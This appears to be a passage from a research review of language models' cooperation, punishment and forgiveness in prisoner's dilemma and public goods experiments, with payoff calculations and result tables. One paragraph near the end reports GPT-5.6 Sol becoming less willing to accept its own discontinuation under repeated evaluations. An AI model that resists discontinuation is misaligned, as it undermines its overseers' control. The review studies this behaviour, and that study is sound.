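In the October 2025 version, the researchers tested only one small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the players couldn't exchange messages. Their method also requires an opponent whose training continues between games. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a model such as GPT-OSS-120B plays when its parameters are fixed.

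A model with fixed parameters can still adapt to the moves it sees within a game, which may create a similar weakness. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small neural networks that were not language models. The researchers first trained a network to recognise an opponent's strategy during a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and play the best reply. They then froze its parameters and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to steer the first into cooperating on unequal terms and took a larger share of the points.

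When Weis and colleagues trained two of these exploiters against each other, both became more cooperative. Networks also learned to cooperate if they played half their training games against other learners and half against random memory-one strategies. Without the random strategies, they ended up defecting against each other, much like the language models that Piche and colleagues trained against copies of themselves. They also defected against each other if the researchers told them at the start which opponent they faced, because they no longer had to work it out from its moves.

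## Free riders and punishment in public goods games

Forgiveness is harder to identify in a group than in a two-player game, because a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, not just the free rider. Language models in public goods games often keep contributing where people would gradually stop. But most of these models played with copies of themselves and had few free riders to forgive. When models could pay to punish others, they often punished in ways that didn't support cooperation.

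### The game and a worked example

Each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The organisers multiply the pool and divide it equally among all members, whatever each one contributed. A player therefore earns

payoff = (e − c) + m × C ÷ N

where e is the number of tokens the player received, c is the player's contribution, C is the whole group's contribution, m is the multiplier and N is the number of players. The multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than N, so each token contributed makes the group richer and the contributor poorer.

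Suppose four players receive 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. Every token in the pool then returns 0.4 tokens to each player. The table shows what players earn if each contributes either everything or nothing.

| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
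| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, 12 more than it would by contributing fully, and reduces each contributor's earnings from 32 to 24.

### Why withholding is a blunt response

If one of the three contributors retaliates by keeping its tokens, the free rider's payoff falls from 44 to 36, but the other two contributors also lose 8 tokens each. The retaliating player gains 12, so its move looks exactly like free riding.

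One retaliating player can't deter free riding either. Suppose a player free rides for one round and then contributes again, and any retaliation lasts one round. The player first gains 12 tokens, then loses 8 for each group member who withholds in response, so deterrence requires at least two members to withhold. If each of the three others forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 24(1 − q) tokens, and free riding yields a net gain on average when q is above 1/2. The corresponding limit in the prisoner's dilemma was 1/3.

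Many experiments therefore add a second stage in which players can punish individual members. Typically, a player pays 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. If each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. The contributors end with 22 each. Punishment restores reciprocity without harming other contributors, but each contributor would earn more by letting the others do the punishing.

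When players can punish free riders, contributions alone don't show whether a player is forgiving. A player who keeps contributing but gives up some of its own payoff to punish a free rider is not forgiving that free rider.

### How people respond to free riders

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to do so. Gächter (2007) argues that this makes voluntary cooperation fragile, because conditional cooperators stop contributing when they encounter free riding. In repeated games without punishment, people typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game goes on.

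Punishment can reverse the decline. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that people punish free riders heavily even when punishing costs them money and brings no material benefit. Players who fell further short of the group's standard received more punishment. The threat of punishment allowed groups to maintain almost complete cooperation.

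### Contributions that don't decline

Two researchers tested whether small, openly available models contribute less in later rounds, as people do. Both used groups of four, ten rounds and the payoffs in the example above.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, randomness, prompt wording and other settings. (A level-k player reasons a fixed number of steps about what others will do.) Average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, whereas they fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round in the human data Teo used for comparison.

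Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 models with published human results and had enough data on the public goods game for 11 of them. People contribute about 50% of their tokens in the first round and about 15% in the last. Eight models were close to the human figure in the first round, but none were in the last. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, and it hardly resembled people, falling from 15% to zero. Two smaller Qwen3 models contributed everything in both the first and last rounds.

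Steady contributions in these groups are weak evidence of forgiveness, because a group made up of copies of one model may have contained no free riders to forgive. Contributions can decline in this game. When Bin Tareaf ran a simple program modelled on human conditional cooperators, its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. The models evidently don't start such a decline themselves, but they might join one that another player started.

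Teo tested this more directly by telling a model how much the other three players would contribute and asking for its own contribution. For every extra token the others gave, the 32-billion-parameter model gave another 0.47 to 0.70, depending on the temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only another 0.12 to 0.23.

Teo concludes that the models are static players that don't revise their behaviour as a game proceeds. The evidence for this is stronger for the smaller models than for the largest, which could clearly respond to other players when the prompt drew attention to them. But even the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature when the prompt announced the final round, whereas people tend to cut back.

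Bin Tareaf also ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. None of the 12 models fell within the human range, which he put at 20% to 50% cooperation. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and the other two in 7% or fewer. That range is a demanding benchmark, since the people in Brussels who played with a fixed partner would also have fallen outside it. The models' rates also depended on details unrelated to cooperation. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two moves lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

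### Punishment that lowers contributions

Both researchers then let players see everyone's contributions and punish each other. Teo's results show how differently people and models responded, measured by average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 |
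| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

At the end of the game, every model was more generous than people when punishment was unavailable, but less generous when it was available. Whether models appear more or less generous than people can therefore depend on whether players have a way to enforce cooperation.

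One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. In the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, agents that contributed more were punished more. Only the 32-billion-parameter model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. These patterns changed with the wording of the prompt, and Teo treats them as needing replication. His software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

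Teo also found almost no retaliation, but he defines it differently from the two-player studies. He measured whether agents that were punished in one round punished others more in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. The prompt said that punishers would stay anonymous, so an agent couldn't have known whom to retaliate against. The result doesn't show how the models respond to free riders.

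Bin Tareaf found a similar failure in a wider range of models. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

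The correlation doesn't establish that punishment caused contributions to fall. It is a correlation across different models, and a model prone to cutting its contributions might also be prone to punishing. But if agents punish high contributors, as happened with three of Teo's models, contributing less is a sensible way to avoid punishment.

### Rewards instead of punishment

Larger models sustained contributions better, but they relied on rewards. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put seven copies of a model in a 15-round game with a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute.

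Agents received another 20 tokens for the second stage. In the group that allowed rewards and punishment, they could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. The prompt didn't give the agents a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the results with a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave people the same kind of choice.

| Players | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
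|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The first four models are conventional, meaning they answer without an extended reasoning stage, and the others are OpenAI reasoning models. Among the conventional models, only Llama matched the average human contribution. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

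The conventional models' preference for rewards is weak evidence of forgiveness, because they had little to forgive. None of their agents ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which is how the researchers defined free riding. The agents also couldn't hold grudges, because their labels changed every round. An agent could punish a low contribution it had just seen, but it couldn't tell whether the same player had given little before.

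The ratios also don't show how much punishment there was. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. Given its average contribution, GPT-4o mini would have earned about 48.9 tokens a round if nobody had punished anyone. It earned 41.4, which implies nearly two punishment tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o mini was therefore far from lenient, even though it rewarded twice as often as it punished and its groups contained no free riders.

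### How reasoning changed giving and punishing

The reasoning models in this experiment contributed less than the conventional ones, but they didn't all free ride. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing around 10 tokens regardless of what happened. In groups of o1-mini, contributions fell to zero over time. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single game.

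In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly by changing how one model answered. They asked GPT-4o to play a single round in a group of four, where each player either kept 100 points or put them all into a pool that doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials, but in 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

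They then compared four pairs of models with and without built-in reasoning, running 100 trials of each game. In one punishment game, the model learned that it had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In the other, it saw one player take points from another. In both, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed to the pool | Punished a partner who gave it nothing | Punished a player who took from someone else |
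|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 99% → 93% | Lower | Higher |

Reasoning lowered contributions in every pair, although Claude's hardly changed. It also made all four models less likely to punish a partner who had given them nothing, and in that narrow sense more forgiving. Not punishing saved a model 6 points, and not contributing saved it 50, since a contributor got half of its 100 points back from the pool. A tendency to favor their own score can therefore explain both changes.

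GPT-4o punished almost every player who took from someone else but only 13% of those who had exploited GPT-4o itself. It may be more tolerant when it is the victim, but the offences also differed, since one player took points and the other only failed to give them. Gemini 2.0 Flash also contributed nearly every time but punished in every trial of both games, so a generous model is not necessarily lenient.

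### Forgiveness, inattention or habit

A model may keep contributing alongside free riders for several reasons. It may detect the free riding and contribute anyway, which is forgiveness. It may not react to what others do. Or it may contribute by default, even when the contribution can't help anyone. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the other players' behaviour and by creating situations in which contributing is pointless.

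Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four and ran 100 ten-round games for each mixture. Contributions stayed extremely high in all-GPT-4o groups. In groups that included o1, GPT-4o's contributions fell over the rounds, and they fell faster when there were more copies of o1. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the other players, and its forgiveness had limits. It still earned less than o1 in the mixed groups.

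Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran both kinds of test on five more recent models. In their game, unlike the standard one, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a probability stated in the prompt. An equal share of the target would be 20 units per player.

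When that probability is zero, contributing costs the player money and benefits nobody. The researchers also placed each model among five scripted players who never contributed. In most cases, the target was out of reach by the seventh round even if everyone gave the maximum, so any further contribution was wasted. The table shows the average number of units a model contributed per game.

| Model | With copies of itself | With copies, no risk of loss | Beside five free riders | Of which wasted after the target was out of reach | Beside five players who always gave 4 |
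|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 |

Qwen and Grok come closest to contributing out of habit. At most four rounds usually remained once the target was out of reach, so a player could waste about 16 units, and these two models wasted 11 or 12. Qwen responded to the free riders by contributing more than usual. This could have been an attempt to make up for the others early in the game, but not after the target was out of reach.

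The other three models almost completely stopped contributing when it became pointless. Gemini is the most interesting case for forgiveness because it gave its usual amount, slightly more than 2 units a round, while five players contributed nothing, and it stopped only when the target was out of reach. That could be patience with the free riders, or pursuit of the target with little regard for who else was contributing.

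An agent may contribute less alongside free riders for reasons other than reciprocity. A reciprocating player would contribute most alongside generous partners, but Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even less alongside players who always gave the maximum than alongside free riders. They seem to have responded to whether their contributions were needed. Only Claude contributed clearly more alongside generous players than alongside free riders.

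Habitual contributions also depended on whether the prompt specified that only the model's own payoff mattered. With no risk of loss, Claude and Gemini contributed about half their units without that statement, but almost nothing under a more neutrally worded prompt that included it. Grok's contributions barely changed.

The collective-risk game had no punishment stage, so a model could penalize free riders only by ending its own contributions. A better test of forgiveness would place one scripted free rider in a standard public goods game, keep its label the same in every round, and let the model punish it. A forgiving model would correctly identify the free rider when asked, but would neither punish it nor reduce its own contributions. None of these experiments had all these features.

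Testing whether a model is excessively forgiving would require people to play the same version of the game, because people don't always react strongly to free riders. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants learned only their group's total contribution. They gave nearly the same amounts whether the scripted player in their group was a free rider, a conditional cooperator or an unconditional cooperator. Average contributions in all three cases began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 over ten rounds. A model that kept contributing under those conditions would hardly seem more forgiving than people.

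## Forgiveness in newer models

Language models released in late 2025 and early 2026 rarely cooperate right after an opponent defects. In the largest comparison, published in April 2026, all 25 models forgave fewer than one in four defections. By that measure, excess forgiveness has largely disappeared. But most of the opponents either defected often or defected only when provoked, so the results are weaker evidence of how a model treats a mostly cooperative partner who occasionally defects. Some Claude models also keep cooperating in the last round, when a partner can defect without risk of retaliation.

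### Twenty-five models and their responses to defection

Affonso tested models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten concerned cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and three others in which players share a resource, a restaurant bill or a crowded bar. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds, listed every earlier round and labelled the moves with neutral letters.

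Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The prisoner's dilemmas had 13 fixed strategies, including always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player.

Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, and sorted the models into types by these two rates.

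| Model | Affonso's type | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict reciprocator | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strict reciprocator | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict reciprocator | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Grudge-holder | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Moderate reciprocator | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Moderate reciprocator | 50.7% | 22.8% |
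| GPT-5.3 | Weak reciprocator | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Unconditional defector | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anti-reciprocator | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso's rates can't show whether a "grudge-holder" plays grim trigger, as the label suggests, or tit-for-tat, because they don't separate rounds in which an opponent has just returned to cooperation from rounds of uninterrupted cooperation. The labels also don't consistently match how often models forgave. Affonso calls GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder, although GPT-4.1 forgave a smaller share of defections (1.5%, compared with 2.8%).

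Affonso suggests that the Claude models' forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% keep one defection from locking both players into mutual defection. Those rates would seldom be enough in a ten-round game. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were stuck in mutual defection and each forgave 4.5% of the time, it would take about 11 rounds on average for either to cooperate.

### Comparing the rates with the limit

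Under the standard payoffs, an agent that always rewards cooperation becomes exploitable when it forgives more than a third of defections. All 25 models forgave a smaller share. The highest rate was 24.1%, for Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral.

The limit is lower for a model that doesn't always reciprocate cooperation. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and q after its opponent defects. An opponent that always cooperates earns 3p points a round, and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns (1 + 4p + 3q)/2. Alternating therefore earns more when q is above (2p − 1)/3. This limit is 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, both far above the models' actual rates of cooperation after a defection.

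For GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, the limit falls to about 11%, below the model's rate of 18.3%. This case is uncertain, because the more detailed response rates that Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded for the model gave the opposite result. When p is below one half, as it is for GPT-5 Nano, alternating beats steady cooperation even if the model never forgives. Against GPT-5 Nano, a steady cooperator would earn about 0.06 points a round and a constant defector 1.04. Defection pays there because the model hardly ever rewards cooperation, not because it forgives too much.

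The payoffs matter as well. Affonso's rates combine all ten cooperation games, and only one of them was a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In the other three versions, mutual cooperation still earned 3 points, but the remaining payoffs changed the limit for an agent that always rewards cooperation:

| Points for defecting on a cooperator | Points for mutual defection | Forgiveness rate above which repeated defection pays |
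|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 (standard) | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | Pays even without forgiveness |

If defecting against a cooperator earns 7 points, a player that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 7 and then 0 against tit-for-tat, more than the 6 it would earn from two rounds of mutual cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6's forgiveness rate of 4.5% is safe under the standard payoffs, but no single limit applies to a rate averaged over games like these.

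### Could a low average hide tolerance of rare defections?

A pooled rate gives most weight to the opponents that defect most. Suppose a model plays one ten-round game against a partner who defects once, before the last round, and another against a constant defector. If it forgives only the single defection, it has forgiven one of the ten defections it could respond to, so its pooled rate is 10%, even though its rate against the mostly cooperative partner is 100%.

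Gemini 3 Flash rarely forgave even a first defection. In the published counts, it faced 1,875 rounds that followed a defection and forgave in about six of them. A ten-round game has at most nine such rounds, so the 1,875 rounds came from at least 209 games, each with a first defection to forgive. Even if every forgiving move answered a first defection, the model forgave fewer than 3% of first defections.

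There is much less evidence on Claude Opus 4.6. It played 179 rounds after an opponent's defection and forgave in about eight. With one trial per combination, the data can't give a precise rate for first defections. The 179 rounds could have come from as few as 20 games, so the model might in principle have forgiven as many as 40% of first defections. A rate that high is unlikely, because the model defected in the second round of 21 games, presumably mostly in response to an opening defection.

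The constant defector isn't the main problem. If Claude Opus 4.6 played it once in each of the four prisoner's dilemmas, those games supplied 36 of the 179 rounds, and excluding them would raise the forgiveness rate to at most 5.6%.

The choice of opponents is a larger gap. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and several of the others never defect first, so a cooperative model has nothing to forgive. The random player defects half the time. None of the 13 strategies mostly cooperates but occasionally defects without provocation, as the opponents did when Fontana and colleagues found Llama 2 so forgiving. Suspicious tit-for-tat comes closest because it opens with a defection, but forgiving that defection would bring steady cooperation, so leniency would benefit the model.

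### Llama 3.3 70B

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Under the standard payoffs and at the model's measured rates, a constant defector would earn about 1.89 points a round and a constant cooperator would earn 0.43. Affonso correctly concludes that an opponent could exploit the model by learning to defect, but forgiveness is only part of the reason. Even if the model never forgave a defection, a constant defector would earn 1 point a round, which is still more than the constant cooperator.

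When Pal and colleagues asked the same model directly for its move after each outcome, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and forgave 26% of betrayals. The forgiveness rate is similar to the one Affonso found, but the response to cooperation is very different. Affonso combined ten games and announced the last round, while Pal and colleagues used one game with no stated end and showed the model only the previous round.

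The labels may also have affected the results. According to Affonso's description of the prompts, the letter that stood for cooperation could change between rounds. A weaker model that tended to repeat letters from the history would then look erratic, regardless of its strategy toward its opponent. Neither result reliably predicts how Llama 3.3 70B would play in another setting.

### Changes across generations

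Overall cooperation moved in opposite directions for OpenAI's and Google's models, but forgiveness ended lower for both. All models in this table played under the same design, with five trials per combination.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
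| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

GPT-5 mini forgives less than GPT-4o mini, but it has also almost stopped rewarding cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash cooperates far more than its predecessors because it responds to cooperation, but it forgives less than either of them. A newer model can therefore cooperate more overall while forgiving less.

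The defection rate rises from about 50% with GPT-4o mini to 94% with GPT-5 mini, which is less than double. Affonso wrongly warns that a company replacing the first model with the second would get one that defects 33 times more often. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

Size explains some of the differences. GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated in 48.4% of rounds. Anthropic's larger models cooperated in about 70%, compared with about 40% for its small Haiku models. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament among more than 100 models, also reports that larger models in a series defected less. These figures don't measure forgiveness, however, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 forgave 5.1% of defections, about the same share as Claude Opus 4.6.

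### Opponents designed to exploit

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests persistent exploitation more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners, with a cover story about investing in one of two projects. Defecting on a cooperator earned 7 points, mutual cooperation 5, mutual defection 3 and cooperating with a defector 2. These payoffs give the same limits on forgiveness as the standard ones.

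Half the partners were extortionists, which cooperated just often enough to encourage cooperation while never scoring lower than the model. The other half were generous, always rewarding cooperation and treating defection leniently. Before the game, the model was told whether its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, it was shown a picture of the partner's face.

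The three models cooperated in 17.7% of rounds with extortionists and 91.2% with generous partners. When the extortionist had a good reputation or none, tit-for-tat was the known strategy that best matched how all three models played. When the extortionist had a bad reputation, Claude and Gemini mostly defected throughout.

In one condition, a partner with a cooperative reputation defected in the first round and then looked regretful. In the published explanations, all three models still retaliated in the second round and described their play as tit-for-tat. Claude wrote that the regret was encouraging but that leaving the defection unpunished would invite more defections.

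These results strengthen the case that models of this generation resist a persistent exploiter. But they leave the same gap as Affonso's, because the generous partners never betrayed a model that kept cooperating. A cooperation rate measured with one prompt also may not hold when the wording changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, describing the same strategic persona at greater length cut cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 from 98.2% to 23.0%.

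### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso found that models differ sharply in whether they stop cooperating in a known last round.

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
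| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0.0% |

People in comparable games typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, according to the research Affonso cites. The Claude figures average over all opponents, including those that always defect. Since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, it probably kept cooperating with nearly every opponent that was still cooperating with it.

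De Melo and colleagues' results support this reading. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 games, GPT-5.2 in none, and Gemini 3 Flash in 55. Affonso, however, groups Gemini 3 Flash with the models that abandon cooperation at the end, so its last-round behaviour evidently depends on the setting.

A partner that expects the model to cooperate in the final round can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Under the standard payoffs, the partner gains 2 points, as it would against tit-for-tat, and the model loses 3. Repeating this in many short games would multiply the gain, but it works only once per game. This weakness is separate from forgiveness because the model has no later round in which to forgive or retaliate.

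Affonso describes the Claude models' cooperation as robust to endgame exploitation. This is true for their partners, who needn't fear a last-minute betrayal. But the Claude models are more exposed to one than models that defect at the end, which would lose nothing by comparison if their partner defected too.

### Cooperation with changing partners

Newer models' cooperation depends heavily on meeting the same partner again. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several arrangements meant to sustain cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from May 2024. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. They instructed each model to maximise its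 own points.

In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and players saw the last three rounds. In two other versions, partners changed every round, and players saw their new partner's recent record. One of these versions also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0% meant everyone defected and 100% meant everyone cooperated fully. The prisoner's dilemma figures below apply the same scale to its average payoffs.

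| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 10% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 59% | 77% |
| Changing partners, with their records | 32% | 41% |
| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | 36% |

In the single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about a fifth of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the others. Players could choose a probability for each move, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised that defecting was better but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation wasn't necessarily generous.

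When partners changed, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a player who had defected in the previous round. This is reluctance to trust a stranger with a bad record rather than refusal to forgive a personal betrayal, but it can spread defection in a similar way. Punishing a defector counts as a defection on the punisher's own record, so its next partner may punish it in turn. Cooperation was lower when players had information about earlier partners, even though this should help them recognise justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle the extra history poorly.

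The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. With repeated play against the same partner, average payoffs across the four games rose from 59% to 99% of the cooperative level. If the cooperative models had been easy to exploit, the less cooperative ones should have spread instead. This is evidence against excess forgiveness, in the sense of forgiveness that makes defection advantageous, although the simulation included only these six models and no opponent built to exploit them.

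### Models released since mid-2026

Early research on the newest models doesn't always measure forgiveness. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In one choice, a model could accept its own discontinuation so that another player would receive 10,000 extra credits. GPT-5.6 Sol became much less willing to make this kind of sacrifice when the prompt described repeated evaluations. The experiment measured what a model would give up for another player, not how it responds after that player has betrayed it.

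## Direct comparisons with human players

Most studies in which people and language models play the same game compare overall cooperation rates, which are weak evidence about forgiveness. Two of them still support some conclusions about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) must have forgiven defections far more often than people did. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) retaliated more readily than people, though it became more lenient when it could talk with its partner.

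### High cooperation with little to forgive

Gao and Raffo had five small open models (Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B) play the 100-round game that Montero-Porras and colleagues had run with people in Brussels. Like the human players, the models chose between blue and yellow, for the same payoffs. In one condition, each model kept the same partner. In the other, the prompt said that the partner would change, and the model played against an agent with no memory of earlier rounds.

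People cooperated about half as often with changing partners as with a fixed one. Most of the models did not show a similar drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only slightly, and Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners. All five models cooperated more than people did when partners changed, and all but Phi also did so with a fixed partner.

The scores give some idea of how the models responded to defection. With these payoffs, each cooperative move by the partner gives a player 3 points, and each defection of the player's own adds 1:

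score = own defections + 3 × partner's cooperative moves

The partner's cooperation rates below are calculated from this formula.

| Player | Own cooperation, fixed partner | Partner's cooperation | Own cooperation, changing partners | Partners' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 56.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 94% | 88% | 86% |
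| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 35% | 50% | 66% |

Qwen's partners never defected in 200 rounds, so it had nothing to forgive. Gemma's fixed partner defected six times, and Gemma defected seven times. Gemma could have retaliated against all six defections, or forgiven all six and defected seven times without provocation, so its forgiveness rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

Only Phi faced frequent defection from a fixed partner. That partner defected in 65 rounds and Phi cooperated in only 28, so Phi forgave fewer than half of the defections. Phi cooperated more with changing partners, perhaps because those partners cooperated nearly twice as often.

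The prompt also complicates the comparison. Gao and Raffo told each model that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and that it should choose only to maximise its points. They wanted to discourage textbook game theory, but the results show how a model plays when told it is human, not how it plays by default. Each figure also comes from a single game. Gao and Raffo suggest that future researchers measure how models respond to a partner's defection.

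### A human experiment repeated with models

Zheng and colleagues used language models to repeat an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. Some games had a known length of one, two or four rounds. In others, a die roll after each round determined whether the game continued. A player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation, 100 for defecting on a cooperator, 35 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers reused the original instructions in the prompt and told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles.

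Six models played each other: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of cooperative moves.

| Game | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% | 30.5% | 1.6% |
| Die, no chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
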